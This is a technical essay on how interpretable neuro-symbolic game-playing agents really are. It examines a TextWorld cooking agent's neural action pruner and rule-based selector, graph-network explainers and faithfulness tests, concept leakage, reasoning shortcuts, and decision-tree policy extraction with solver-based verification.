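Suppose the player holds a raw, uncut potato that the recipe needs sliced and fried, and the agent slices it. The scores, 4 for slicing and 3 for dicing, show why the agent sliced the potato instead of dicing it. They don't show why it cut the potato at that point instead of cooking it, because the selector never scored a cooking action.

Scoring the cooking actions by hand would not help, because scores are only comparable within one action type. If the "cook" rule also had four edges (the player holds the potato, the recipe needs it fried, it belongs to the recipe and it is raw), frying would score 4, the same as slicing. If the miner had found a fifth edge for cooking, frying could win by 5 to 4 just because its rule has more edges.

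The edges of the "cut" rule don't explain when the agent cuts, either. Say the agent picks up the knife and the potato, then takes a carrot from the fridge before slicing the potato. All four edges were already in the graph when it reached for the carrot, so they can't explain why it waited until after that to slice the potato.

Mu and colleagues make a similar complaint about older hierarchical reinforcement learning agents, in which a high-level policy sets a sub-goal and a low-level policy picks the actions. They object that these agents can't explain how a specific decision relates to the state, because the low-level policy is still a black box. In their own design, the high level is the black box, so a reader can learn why the agent chose this cut but not why it was cutting at all.

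### How much of the choice the network makes

Two calculations with assumed numbers give a sense of scale. For the first, suppose the game offers 28 actions, about the average for level 4, and the pruner's action type leaves 4 of them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the options:

whole choice: log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits

left for the selector: log₂ 4 = 2 bits

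settled by the pruner: 4.8 − 2 = 2.8 bits

Measured in bits, the network would settle about 58 per cent of the choice before any rule applied. This figure treats all 28 actions as equally likely, which they are not in real play. It also counts only the number of options, not how hard it is to choose between them. Mu and colleagues gave the action type to a network because they expected it to be the harder part, so the figure may understate what the network contributes.

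The other calculation concerns errors. Suppose the pruner outputs the right type 97 per cent of the time, independently at each step, and a task takes 20 steps. The chance of no pruner error in the whole task is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Even with perfect rules, the agent would get through only 54 per cent of 20-step tasks, and 22 per cent of 50-step tasks, without choosing a wrong action type. For a 95 per cent chance of completing a 20-step task without such an error, the pruner would have to be correct at about 99.7 per cent of steps.

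The agent could recover from some of these errors, such as taking the wrong food, by going back for the right one. Others would end the game. The selector always returns an action, so if the pruner wrongly outputs "cook", the agent cooks something. Errors also probably cluster, because a network that makes an error in a kitchen at one step is likely to make another there at the next. If so, more runs would be free of errors than the calculation predicts, and the remaining runs would each have more errors on average. Mu and colleagues report game scores but not how often the pruner is right, so nobody can replace the assumed 97 per cent with a measured figure.

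### Where other designs put the opaque choice

A mixture of experts is a policy made of several simpler policies, the experts, and a gate that picks or blends them. Mu and colleagues use the term for their variant that replaces the rules with a network, so that both the gate and the experts are networks. By the same definition, their main design is a mixture with readable experts and an unreadable gate. Several other groups have built similar designs.

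The most closely related system is the HyperCombinator, which controls simulated robots (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024, *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*). At every step, a neural network picks one of a small number of linear sub-policies, each of which computes the robot's movements as weighted sums of physical quantities such as joint positions. An ordinary network can also be broken down into linear pieces, but there are far too many to study. Even a small network used about 950 different pieces in a run of 1,000 steps. With only 8 sub-policies, the HyperCombinator scored 0.81 on average over a set of control tasks, compared with 0.87 for a standard neural policy.

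Wabartha and Pineau are more open about the gate than Mu and colleagues. One of the six properties they say an interpretable policy of this kind should have is that people can easily understand how an input leads to the choice of a sub-policy. They state that their design lacks this property, and call the agent "interpretable conditioned on the choice of a sub-policy".

They also point out that an input can have a weight of zero in the chosen sub-policy and still be the reason the network chose that sub-policy. For example, a robot's tilt might make the network switch to a sub-policy for getting up, in which tilt has no weight. Anyone who read only the weights would conclude that tilt didn't matter. Similarly, the "cut" rule contains no edge about the knife, yet (knife, in, player) may be what led the pruner to output "cut".

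In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes five candidate rules at each step, and a small attention network picks one by comparing numerical codes for the rules and the state. The language model then turns that rule into an action and writes an explanation. One rule for issuing heat alerts is to warn the public above 105 °F if at least three warnings remain in the budget. A reader can easily follow this rule but can't find out why the network picked it over the other four. The rule also doesn't strictly determine the action, because a language model has to apply it.

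In a survey of 40 people, participants preferred these explanations to those of an agent that reasoned in free text. But the survey measured only preference, which is a poor guide to understanding. During training, a language model also judged whether each rule was compatible with the chosen action, and it answered yes every time. Tec and colleagues take this as a sign that such direct judgments of explanations can show little.

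BlendRL, a design for Atari games, can reverse the arrangement. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, combine a neural policy that sees the screen with a logic policy that applies weighted rules to a list of objects:

final probabilities = β · neural + (1 − β) · logic

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and can come from readable rules. In Kangaroo, these rules give more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or a falling coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is nearby. Agents with readable blending rules outperformed agents with a neural blender in both games where Shindo and colleagues compared them.

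A reader of BlendRL can tell when the network is in control but not what it will do. Suppose β, the weight on the neural policy, is 0.8. If the neural policy gives "punch" a probability of 0.9 and "up" 0.1, and the logic policy gives "up" a probability of 1, the final probabilities are 0.72 for "punch" and 0.28 for "up". The agent will probably punch, even though the readable rules chose "up". β is high when a monkey is close, which is when a reader would most want an explanation.

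Some designs make both levels readable. In *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024), the gate computes a weighted sum for each of eight linear experts, and the expert with the largest sum controls the robot. A reader can see why one expert was chosen over another by subtracting one sum from the other, just as with slicing and dicing. SMoSE beat earlier readable methods on five of six simulated robots, but on Swimmer it scored 45 against about 280. Each decision for the two-legged Walker2d robot also involves 360 parameters, so Vincze and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate the gate and make it easier to read.

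In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) tie each expert to a state from the agent's recorded experience. An expert's influence depends on how close the current state is to that recorded state. They still use a complex network, but only to predict future rewards during learning. *MoËT* (2019) describes a mixture of decision-tree experts with a gating function, and training alternates between fitting the trees and fitting the gating function.

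| Design | Can a reader see why this part is in control? | Can a reader see why it chose this action? |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | No, a graph network chose it | Yes, from edge counts |
| Wabartha and Pineau | No, a neural network chose it | Yes, from weighted sums |
| Tec and colleagues | No, an attention network chose it | Partly, a language model applies a readable rule |
| Shindo and colleagues, with blending rules | Yes, from weighted rules | Only for the logic policy |
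| Vincze and colleagues | Yes, from weighted sums | Yes, from weighted sums |
| Akrour and colleagues | Yes, from closeness to an example | Yes, from simple experts |

An opaque gate is therefore a design choice, at least when a short, fixed list of numbers describes the robot's state. A simple weighted sum is harder to apply to a kitchen graph because the graph changes size from state to state.

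### What a readable label is worth

The pruner at least outputs a word that people understand, whereas the high-level policy in some hierarchical agents passes down a "latent" sub-goal, a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. Developers of the two-step policy can therefore log a sequence such as "take, take, cut, cook, prepare" and see where it went wrong. Wabartha and Pineau similarly log the HyperCombinator's sub-policies, and the log shows repeating cycles as the robot moves.

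People can also check a label before the agent acts on it. A few lines of code could reject "prepare" whenever the graph shows that an ingredient still needs cutting, and a programmer could write them without understanding the network. This is an advantage over an agent that scores every action with one network. But the programmer has to know the right answer already. The log would show that the pruner output "prepare" too early, but not what in the kitchen caused the mistake, so a developer couldn't predict which other kitchens would cause it.

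The unexplained choice is now among a handful of action types instead of 28 actions, but the reasoning behind it may be no simpler.

A developer who wants to know why an action type was chosen could replace the network with a readable model, such as a decision tree, or keep the network and try to explain its outputs afterwards.

### How an explainer selects edges

Programs called explainers look for the part of a graph that mattered to a network's prediction. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the first general one for graph networks was GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019. It looks for a small subgraph G_S that maximises:

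H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

Y is the network's prediction and H measures uncertainty. H(Y) doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the prediction least uncertain when it is the network's only input.

Trying every subgraph is impossible for all but tiny graphs. The eight-edge kitchen has 256 possible sets of edges, but a graph with 60 edges has more than a billion billion. GNNExplainer therefore searches step by step. *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (2026) describes a version for a network that predicts control settings. Applied to the pruner, it would work like this:

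1. Give every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the edge the network receives.
2. Run the pruner on the masked graph.
3. Calculate a penalty that rises if the prediction moves away from the original, if many edges stay switched on, or if masks settle between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the masks slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeat.

The edges with masks near 1 form the explanation. Some other explainers measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each input, and others read the attention weights of networks that have them. CF-GNNExplainer finds the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. For the pruner, that would come closest to answering "why cut and not cook?".

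### Does the explanation match the network?

An explanation can look sensible without being faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what the network computed. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the graph. In this invented example, an explainer has named (potato, needs, sliced) and (potato, is, uncut) as the reasons for "cut":

| Edges that the pruner receives | Probability of "cut" |
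|---|---|
| All edges | 0.95 |
| Only the two named edges | 0.93 |
| All except the two named edges | 0.10 |

The second row suggests that the two edges are sufficient for the prediction, and the third suggests that they are necessary. Even these numbers would be open to doubt, because a graph with two edges describes a kitchen without a player, a knife or a stove. The pruner was not trained on such graphs, so its output for them may be a poor guide to its output for real kitchens.

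In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) examine the strictest version of this test, in which changing the explanation always affects the output and changing the rest of the graph never does. They prove that for an injective network, one that gives different neighbourhoods different internal representations, the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. For the pruner, such an explanation would include every edge in the kitchen graph.

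This result doesn't rule out useful explanations of the pruner. Mu and colleagues don't show that their network is injective. The proof also counts any change in the output, even from 0.95 to 0.949, while a reader only wants to know why "cut" scored highest. Azzolin and colleagues accept that giving up strict faithfulness allows smaller, more informative explanations. But someone then has to measure how faithful each explanation is, and they show that the common measures disagree.

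One popular measure of an explanation's faithfulness barely changes when the explanation is padded with irrelevant edges. It tests whether deleting random edges from the explanation changes the prediction. When an explanation grew from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, its score rose from 18 to 21. Its score on a corrected measure fell from 54 to 34, as it should when irrelevant edges are added. Azzolin and colleagues also found that switching measures changed which of three networks had the most faithful explanations. Those differences were within the variation between training runs, so they are weaker evidence than the padding result.

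Explainers can work well. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a graph network that looks for intrusions in records of computer activity. The network raised an alert after a web server program launched a command shell, a common sign of an attack. The explainer ranked the edge representing that launch highest, and deleting it cut the anomaly score by 78 per cent and removed the alert. In nearly all the cases tested, deleting a top-ranked edge had this effect, while deleting a low-ranked one changed little. This is good evidence that the top edges mattered to the network, but it doesn't show that the list was complete.

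A test on a single graph may still mislead. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. Removing an ordinary carbon–carbon bond from one molecule had a measured effect of 0.35, which made the bond look important. Averaged over many variants of the molecule, the effect was only 0.03, and a statistical test found no evidence that it differed from zero. In the averaged results, two nitro groups looked important instead, and chemists associate these groups with mutations.

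Yu and colleagues conclude that the averaged explanation is more faithful, but that doesn't quite follow. The network may have relied on the carbon–carbon bond in that one molecule, even though a chemist would call this a mistake. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle made the same kind of mistake, and an explanation that left out the paddle because following it made no sense would have been useless. Averaging helps to find out what a network usually does, which is a different question from why it produced a particular output.

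Both questions matter for the pruner. A developer investigating a ruined meal needs the reason for one output, while someone approving the agent for new kitchens needs to know its general behaviour. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025), which applies GNNExplainer to a particle physics network, warns that conclusions from one graph are not guaranteed to extend to the whole problem. *GnnXemplar* (2025) addresses general behaviour by describing in plain English the patterns a network associates with each class. For the pruner, such a description might be "cut when a recipe ingredient in hand is still whole". But it would only approximate the network, and a reader couldn't tell in which kitchens it was wrong.

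Explanations can also change when the graph changes slightly. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, note that most methods look only for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction and ignore whether the explanation is stable or consists of patterns that people recognise. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* points out that outside artificial tests there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare with.

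### Networks that supply their own explanations

Instead of explaining the pruner's decisions afterwards, designers could build a pruner that selects the part of the input each decision is based on. In a self-explainable graph network, an extractor picks a subgraph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. This seems to guarantee that the subgraph is a faithful explanation of the prediction.

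Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show how the guarantee fails. In one of their tasks, the network has to tell whether a graph contains more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the colours itself, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not. The classifier learns this code and is always right. The user sees a violet or green node as the explanation, although the decision was based on the number of red and blue nodes.

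A self-explaining pruner could do the same in a kitchen. The extractor might determine the action type from the whole graph, then pass on an edge about the fridge to signal "cut" and an edge about the counter to signal "cook". The agent would play perfectly, but none of its explanations would show why it chose an action.

Azzolin and colleagues proved that several popular designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. They then trained three designs on four datasets to give deliberately irrelevant explanations, such as background pixels or punctuation marks. In 11 of the 12 cases, the networks closely reproduced these explanations, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved.

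These fakes made it possible to test faithfulness measures, because a good measure should reject all of them. The table gives the percentage of fakes that each of three measures rejected, as a range over the three designs.

| Data | Swap the rest of the graph | Delete the explanation | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 0–3 | 15–27 | 48–49 |
| Handwritten digits | 99 | 38–58 | 100 |
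| Molecules | 99 | 4–5 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 7–14 | 9–44 | 49–62 |

Replacing the rest of the graph with part of another graph caught nearly every fake explanation on digits and molecules, but almost none on coloured nodes. The new measure keeps the explanation, adds back different portions of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if the prediction changes. It was the most reliable overall, but still missed about half of the fakes on coloured nodes with 50 attempts per graph. It can also reject a faithful explanation if one of the altered graphs is too unusual, and it doesn't detect irrelevant edges included alongside the real reasons.

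Useless explanations also appeared when nobody planted them. One design classified handwritten digits with 87 per cent accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and the new measure rejected more than 99 per cent of its explanations. Another design highlighted the digit itself, and the measure rejected only about 2 per cent. On sentences, that second design returned the entire graph as its explanation, which passed every time but was uninformative. Azzolin and colleagues had tuned the networks to give short explanations, so the results don't show how often useless ones appear under ordinary settings. But a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of explanation a network will give.

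*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) reports that, for a limited but important family of tasks, the explanations of some popular designs match prime implicants, the minimal sufficient reasons that Marques-Silva calls abductive explanations. In general, however, they can be less informative than prime implicants, and they fit poorly with accepted notions of faithfulness. When Azzolin and colleagues changed the architecture so that the final prediction used only nodes in the explanation, faithfulness improved in 10 of 15 comparisons, although accuracy dropped in two of them. Forcing the scores of irrelevant edges to exactly zero reduced one design's accuracy from 92 to 53 per cent on one dataset.

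An explanation of the pruner is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test, which is how *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* recommends using explanations in science. If an explainer reports that the pruner outputs "cut" because of (potato, is, uncut), a developer can put the agent in a kitchen where the potato is already sliced and check whether the agent still tries to cut it.

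## What if the facts the rules read are also learned?

Mu and colleagues' agent doesn't have to work out what is in the kitchen, because the game's program gives it an accurate graph. A robot in a real kitchen would get camera images instead, and the player of an ordinary text game gets prose. A neural network would then have to produce the graph's edges, so anyone relying on the "cut" rule would also be relying on another part of the system that nobody can read.

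Suppose this network misreads the recipe and produces (potato, needs, diced) when the potato should be sliced. Dicing now scores 4 and slicing 3, so the agent dices the potato and loses the game. The selector has applied a sound rule correctly to a false fact. The winning score is the highest possible, so a warning triggered by low scores would not catch the mistake. The error is in grounding, the link between a symbol in a rule and the thing in the world it is meant to stand for.

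### How a network builds a graph from text

GATA, the main agent of Adhikari and colleagues, builds its own graph. After each action, the game prints new text, and a network combines it with that action and the previous graph to produce an updated "belief graph". This graph has a number between −1 and 1 for every possible edge, expressing how strongly the network links two entities by a given relation. With 99 entities and 10 relations, that makes 99 × 99 × 10 = 98,010 numbers.

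Adhikari and colleagues train the graph builder without any true graphs. In one version, a second network learns to reproduce the game's text from the belief graph, so the graph has to contain whatever the text described. In another, the second network learns to distinguish the real text from text taken from another moment. They then freeze the graph builder and train a separate network to choose actions.

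In either exercise, any pattern of numbers works if the second network can decode it, so the number for (potato, needs, sliced) doesn't have to rise when the recipe calls for sliced potato. Adhikari and colleagues therefore don't expect people to understand these graphs, and they suspect that some of the numbers reflect the grammar of the game's sentences.

To find out what the belief graphs contain, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts how two entities are related. It uses the ten numbers that the belief graph holds for that pair and numerical codes for the two entities. In new games, the probe was completely right for 65 to 70 per cent of related pairs and 84 to 86 per cent of unrelated ones. With true graphs, it was right for 97 per cent of related pairs and 96 per cent of unrelated ones. The belief graphs therefore contain much of the information about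 how entities are related. But the probe could combine all ten numbers, so its success doesn't show that the number labelled "needs" means that something is needed.

A rough calculation shows what such errors would do to the "cut" rule. Suppose a designer used the better probe's output as the graph, with independent errors, and every false relation between the potato and a way of cutting it was a false "needs" edge. Slicing wins outright only if the true edge is present and the false edges for dicing and chopping are both absent:

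0.70 × 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.52

In another 40 per cent of cases, slicing would tie with at least one wrong cut, and in the remaining 8 per cent a wrong cut would score highest. Real errors would not be independent, and some false relations would be harmless, so these figures show only roughly how large the problem is.

Adhikari and colleagues also built a variant with readable edges. They used true graphs to train a network to write commands such as "add player shed at" and "delete player backyard at". The table compares the test scores of agents trained on 100 games per level. All of these agents choose actions with a neural network.

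| What the agent receives | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 62.5 | 32.0 | 38.3 | 17.7 |
| Learned graph of numbers | 62.5 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| Learned graph of readable edges | 45.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 10.5 |
| True graph | 100 | 90.0 | 68.3 | 37.3 |

The readable learned graph was worse than the plain text on three levels and no better on the fourth. Adhikari and colleagues think errors accumulate because a wrong edge stays in the graph until a later command deletes it. A graph of numbers can recover more gradually. The true graph's lead is also partly due to its including facts about rooms the player has not yet visited. Even so, an agent that needs readable edges can't rely on those edges being accurate.

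### The names of the edges

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes part of a program does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". McDermott thought this researcher was begging the question "until proven innocent", and was also the person most likely to be misled. He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

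In Mu and colleagues' agent, the name "needs" is justified because TextWorld's own program adds that edge when the recipe requires a step, and ends the game if the player does something else. In GATA's belief graph, "needs" is a label that the designers attached to a block of numbers before training. If they had labelled it "G0034", a reader would ask what it stood for, and the probe would be the best available evidence. A rule that used those numbers would look just as readable as the real "cut" rule, because it would use the same words.

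### What random errors do to the rules

Mu and colleagues tested their rules on damaged graphs, but not on a learned one. They added edges that joined two random entities with a random relation, and deleted some of the true edges. The table shows selected results. Each cell gives the score of the neural agent that served as the teacher, then the score of the two-step policy.

| Edges added, edges dropped | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
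|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.3 / 100 | 100 / 65.5 |
| 20%, 6% | 100 / 92 | 93 / 82 | 86 / 93 | 44 / 41 |
| 60%, none | 100 / 100 | 85 / 100 | 76 / 93 | 8 / 59 |
| 60%, 6% | 100 / 91 | 76 / 80 | 60 / 96 | 10 / 46 |

With 60 per cent more edges and 6 per cent dropped, the two-step policy lost 29 per cent of its level 4 score and the neural agent lost 89 per cent. With only the added edges, the two-step policy lost 9 per cent and the neural agent lost 91 per cent.

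In level 1, however, dropped edges lowered the two-step policy's score by up to 9 points and didn't affect the neural agent's. In level 2, with 20 per cent of edges added and 6 per cent dropped, the two-step policy's score fell by 18 per cent and the neural agent's by 6 per cent. At the same setting in level 4, the neural agent's score fell much further than the two-step policy's but was still slightly higher, at 44 to 41.

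The scoring formula explains much of this pattern. Suppose a graph has 50 edges, so adding 60 per cent means adding 30 random edges. If there are about 98,000 possible edges, a particular harmful one, such as (potato, needs, diced), has about a 0.03 per cent chance of being among the 30. Most of the others are nonsense like (fridge, needs, bedroom), which no rule mentions. The neural agent takes every edge as input, so nonsense edges can change its output.

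If the deletions remove 6 per cent of the true edges, however, there is a 6 per cent chance that they remove (potato, needs, sliced). A random choice among the tied cuts would then be wrong two times in three, and a wrong cut would lose three of the four level 1 points, so the expected loss is 0.06 × 2/3 × 3/4, or about 3 points out of 100. The measured losses with 6 per cent dropped were larger, between 4 and 9 points, so the pruner may also have made mistakes, or the sample of 20 games may have been unlucky.

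These tests show that the rules can ignore clutter, but they are weaker evidence about how the rules handle a graph built by a network, because a network's errors tend to be plausible and to recur. In one example from Adhikari and colleagues, the network had to reproduce the description of a kitchen from the belief graph. The cookbook was on the table and the knife on the counter, but the reproduced text swapped them and left out the potato. A system that regularly confused "sliced" with "diced" would corrupt very few edges, but those edges would be the ones that determine which cut to make. Mu and colleagues also ran their noise tests on the training games, so the results don't show how the policy handles errors in a new kitchen.

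### When a concept carries extra information

Researchers have studied learned symbols most closely in concept bottleneck models. In these models, a network converts the input, usually an image, into values for concepts that people have named, and a simpler model predicts the answer from those values. An agent with a learned graph and readable rules has a similar structure, with edges in place of concepts.

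A concept can be accurate and still carry information that doesn't belong to it, which researchers call concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict that the person pictured is male. The paper notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance.

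*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of leakage:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the value the network predicts, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The concept leaks if its predicted value reveals more about the answer than its true value does.

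Leakage often occurs through the decimals in a network's outputs. As an invented example, suppose a network outputs 0.98 for "the potato is uncut" when the recipe calls for slicing, and 0.92 when it calls for dicing. A person would read both numbers as "uncut", but a second network could learn to choose the cut from the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to such "soft" values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, rounding every concept to 0 or 1, which Mu and colleagues' selector would require anyway. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage still happens with rounded values, though less of it.

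Recent tests suggest that the training method affects leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a check that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images or the answers, so a model that still predicts well must get its information some other way. A model trained with complete concept labels showed no sign of leakage, while one that learned its concepts without labels leaked strongly.

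However, a model can have a low leakage score even though its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information predicted concepts carried about the answer than the true concepts did. The difference was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for ProbCBM, the leakiest design, and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicted the answer directly from the image, so its concepts didn't explain its predictions. The figures come from a single training run, so the ranking of the other models is less certain than this point about ECBM.

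Some versions of GATA similarly give the game's text directly to the network that chooses actions, along with the belief graph. These versions scored best on average, but even a perfectly readable graph would not fully explain their choices.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A symbol can also stand for the wrong thing. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives correct answers that obey its rules even though it has learned the wrong meanings for its concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes an earlier consensus that correct rules would ensure that a system learned good concepts.

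One of Marconato and colleagues' examples uses pictures of handwritten digits. A network assigns a digit to each picture, and a fixed rule adds the two digits. Training reveals only the sums:

- pictures of 4 and 5: the sum is 9
- pictures of 3 and 2: the sum is 5

The network could learn the correct digits, but it could also read a picture of 4 as 3, a 5 as 6, a 3 as 1 and a 2 as 4. The sums are then 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, both correct. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 different assignments fit the training data and only one is right. The error shows up when the network gets a new combination, such as pictures of 4 and 2, where it would answer 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 6.

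Two more sums would remove every shortcut here. If two pictures of 5 must add up to 10, each picture has to mean 5, so a picture of 4 has to mean 4. If pictures of 5 and 3 must add up to 8, the picture of 3 has to mean 3, so a picture of 2 has to mean 2.

In other tasks, no amount of data helps. Marconato and colleagues describe a car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa will make the car stop at all the right moments, even if the training data include every possible combination. But its explanations will be wrong, because it will report a red light when someone is crossing the road. If an ambulance used the same network with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, it would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

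The "cut" rule has the same kind of symmetry, because every edge counts as one point. Suppose a network consistently swapped two of the facts about each food, so that (potato, in, player) appeared when the potato was uncut and (potato, is, uncut) appeared when the player was holding it. Every score and every choice the selector made would stay the same. But a reader checking the reasons for a cut would get two false statements whenever only one of the facts was true. The swap might show up in the pruner or the rules for other action types, but never in the "cut" rule. A swap of "sliced" and "diced" would be easier to catch, because the agent would cut food the wrong way and ruin the meal.

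A formal proof about the rule has the same weakness. Marconato and colleagues point out that if someone proves that a car always stops for pedestrians, the proof applies to whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

Shortcuts also occur in reinforcement learning. Marconato and colleagues describe work by Umili and colleagues in which an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The task treats the two objects alike, so the agent can swap its concepts of them without losing any reward. Umili and colleagues found that commonly used task descriptions allow an extremely high number of shortcuts. The swaps did no harm within a single task, but they can cause failures when the agent reuses its concepts in new tasks.

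It would help to know in advance whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that this question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers it in polynomial time for every set of rules. The paper also shows that shortcuts can remain even when the rules force the network to tell all the concepts apart, because the network may still attach the wrong names to them.

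A system that learns both its rules and its concepts can have far more shortcuts, because errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. This would be a concern if Mu and colleagues' miner worked from a learned graph, because it would find whichever symbols tended to accompany cutting, regardless of what they stood for.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, so that training penalises the network for classifying a pedestrian as a red light. People have to do the labelling, which is expensive, and in the worst case they would have to cover every combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. In results collected by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels prevented all shortcuts in tasks with digits and simple shapes, but not in a driving task with real dashcam images.

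TextWorld provides the labels without extra work, but the readable variant that Adhikari and colleagues trained with them still scored poorly. Labels can define what an edge is supposed to mean, but the network may still get the edge wrong.

A model that processes both images and text could supply labels more cheaply. Marconato and colleagues, citing studies from 2025, warn that such models can misidentify even basic visual concepts, so someone would have to check how accurately a current model labels the kitchen.

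Training on several tasks at once can also rule out shortcuts, but it requires collecting answers for each task, and the tasks need to be chosen carefully. In the digit example, asking for products as well as sums reduces the 60 possible assignments to four, although Marconato and colleagues state that only the correct one remains. Swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gives the right sums and products, because the order of the numbers makes no difference to either.

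People can label fewer concepts if they know which ones to check. In a method called bears, developers train several networks to give correct answers while encouraging them to ground their concepts differently. Where the networks disagree about a concept, correct answers alone don't determine its meaning, so a person can label those cases first. This took fewer labels than asking about the concepts that a single network was unsure of, because a single network is often confident about badly grounded concepts. However, bears requires training 5 to 10 networks instead of one.

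A person can also correct a concept while the system is running, for example by changing (potato, needs, diced) to (potato, needs, sliced) before the agent cuts. With Mu and colleagues' selector, the correction's effect is easy to predict, because slicing gains a point and dicing loses one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that leakage makes such corrections less effective. If a later network relies on extra information in a concept's value, replacing the value removes that information. The person also has to compare the graph with the recipe to notice the error, since the agent's scores look the same as they would for a correct cut.

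## Which checks show more than reading the rules?

A person who reads the "cut" rule can't tell whether the action pruner will output "cut" at the right moment or whether the edge (potato, needs, sliced) is true. Other checks can test some of these assumptions, but each needs something the rule doesn't contain, such as a model of how the kitchen works or a list of actions the agent must never take.

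### Copying the network into a tree

Developers can replace a neural network with a decision tree and then prove things about the tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for this called VIPER:

1. The network plays, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program fits a decision tree to the recordings.
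3. The tree plays, and the network labels every state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds these states to the recordings, fits a new tree and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

The third step matters because a tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network would never reach. VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is expensive:

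weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network expects from state s, and min Q(s, a) is the total it expects after the worst available action. If the agent is holding a potato and has three points still to earn, and a wrong cut would lose them all, the weight is 3. If no action can do harm, the weight is 0. In the Atari game Pong, a perfect player needed a decision tree of 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with an older method that treats all mistakes alike.

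Mu and colleagues recorded only their teacher's play, with some random actions mixed in. This may be one reason their policy scores 65.5 on level 4 training games that the teacher plays perfectly. In control tasks and simulated robots, Kohler and colleagues found that copying an expert's play worked worse than having the expert label the states the student reached. Mu and colleagues could test this by having the teacher label the states that the two-step policy reaches.

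A solver can check the finished tree. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. They wrote the tree, the motion of the ball and the condition that the paddle misses as one set of constraints, then used a solver to search for a solution. A solution would be a game that the tree loses, so if none exists, the tree can never lose.

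The tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in tests, but the solver found a losing game. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two separate fixes, adding a node to the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

### How far the proofs reach

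Proofs about an agent's behaviour usually cover a limited number of steps. For cart-pole, a task where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained trees with VIPER's method on a version of cart-pole and picked three with near-perfect scores. All three passed a ten-step proof, but two failed in some runs before step 200. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

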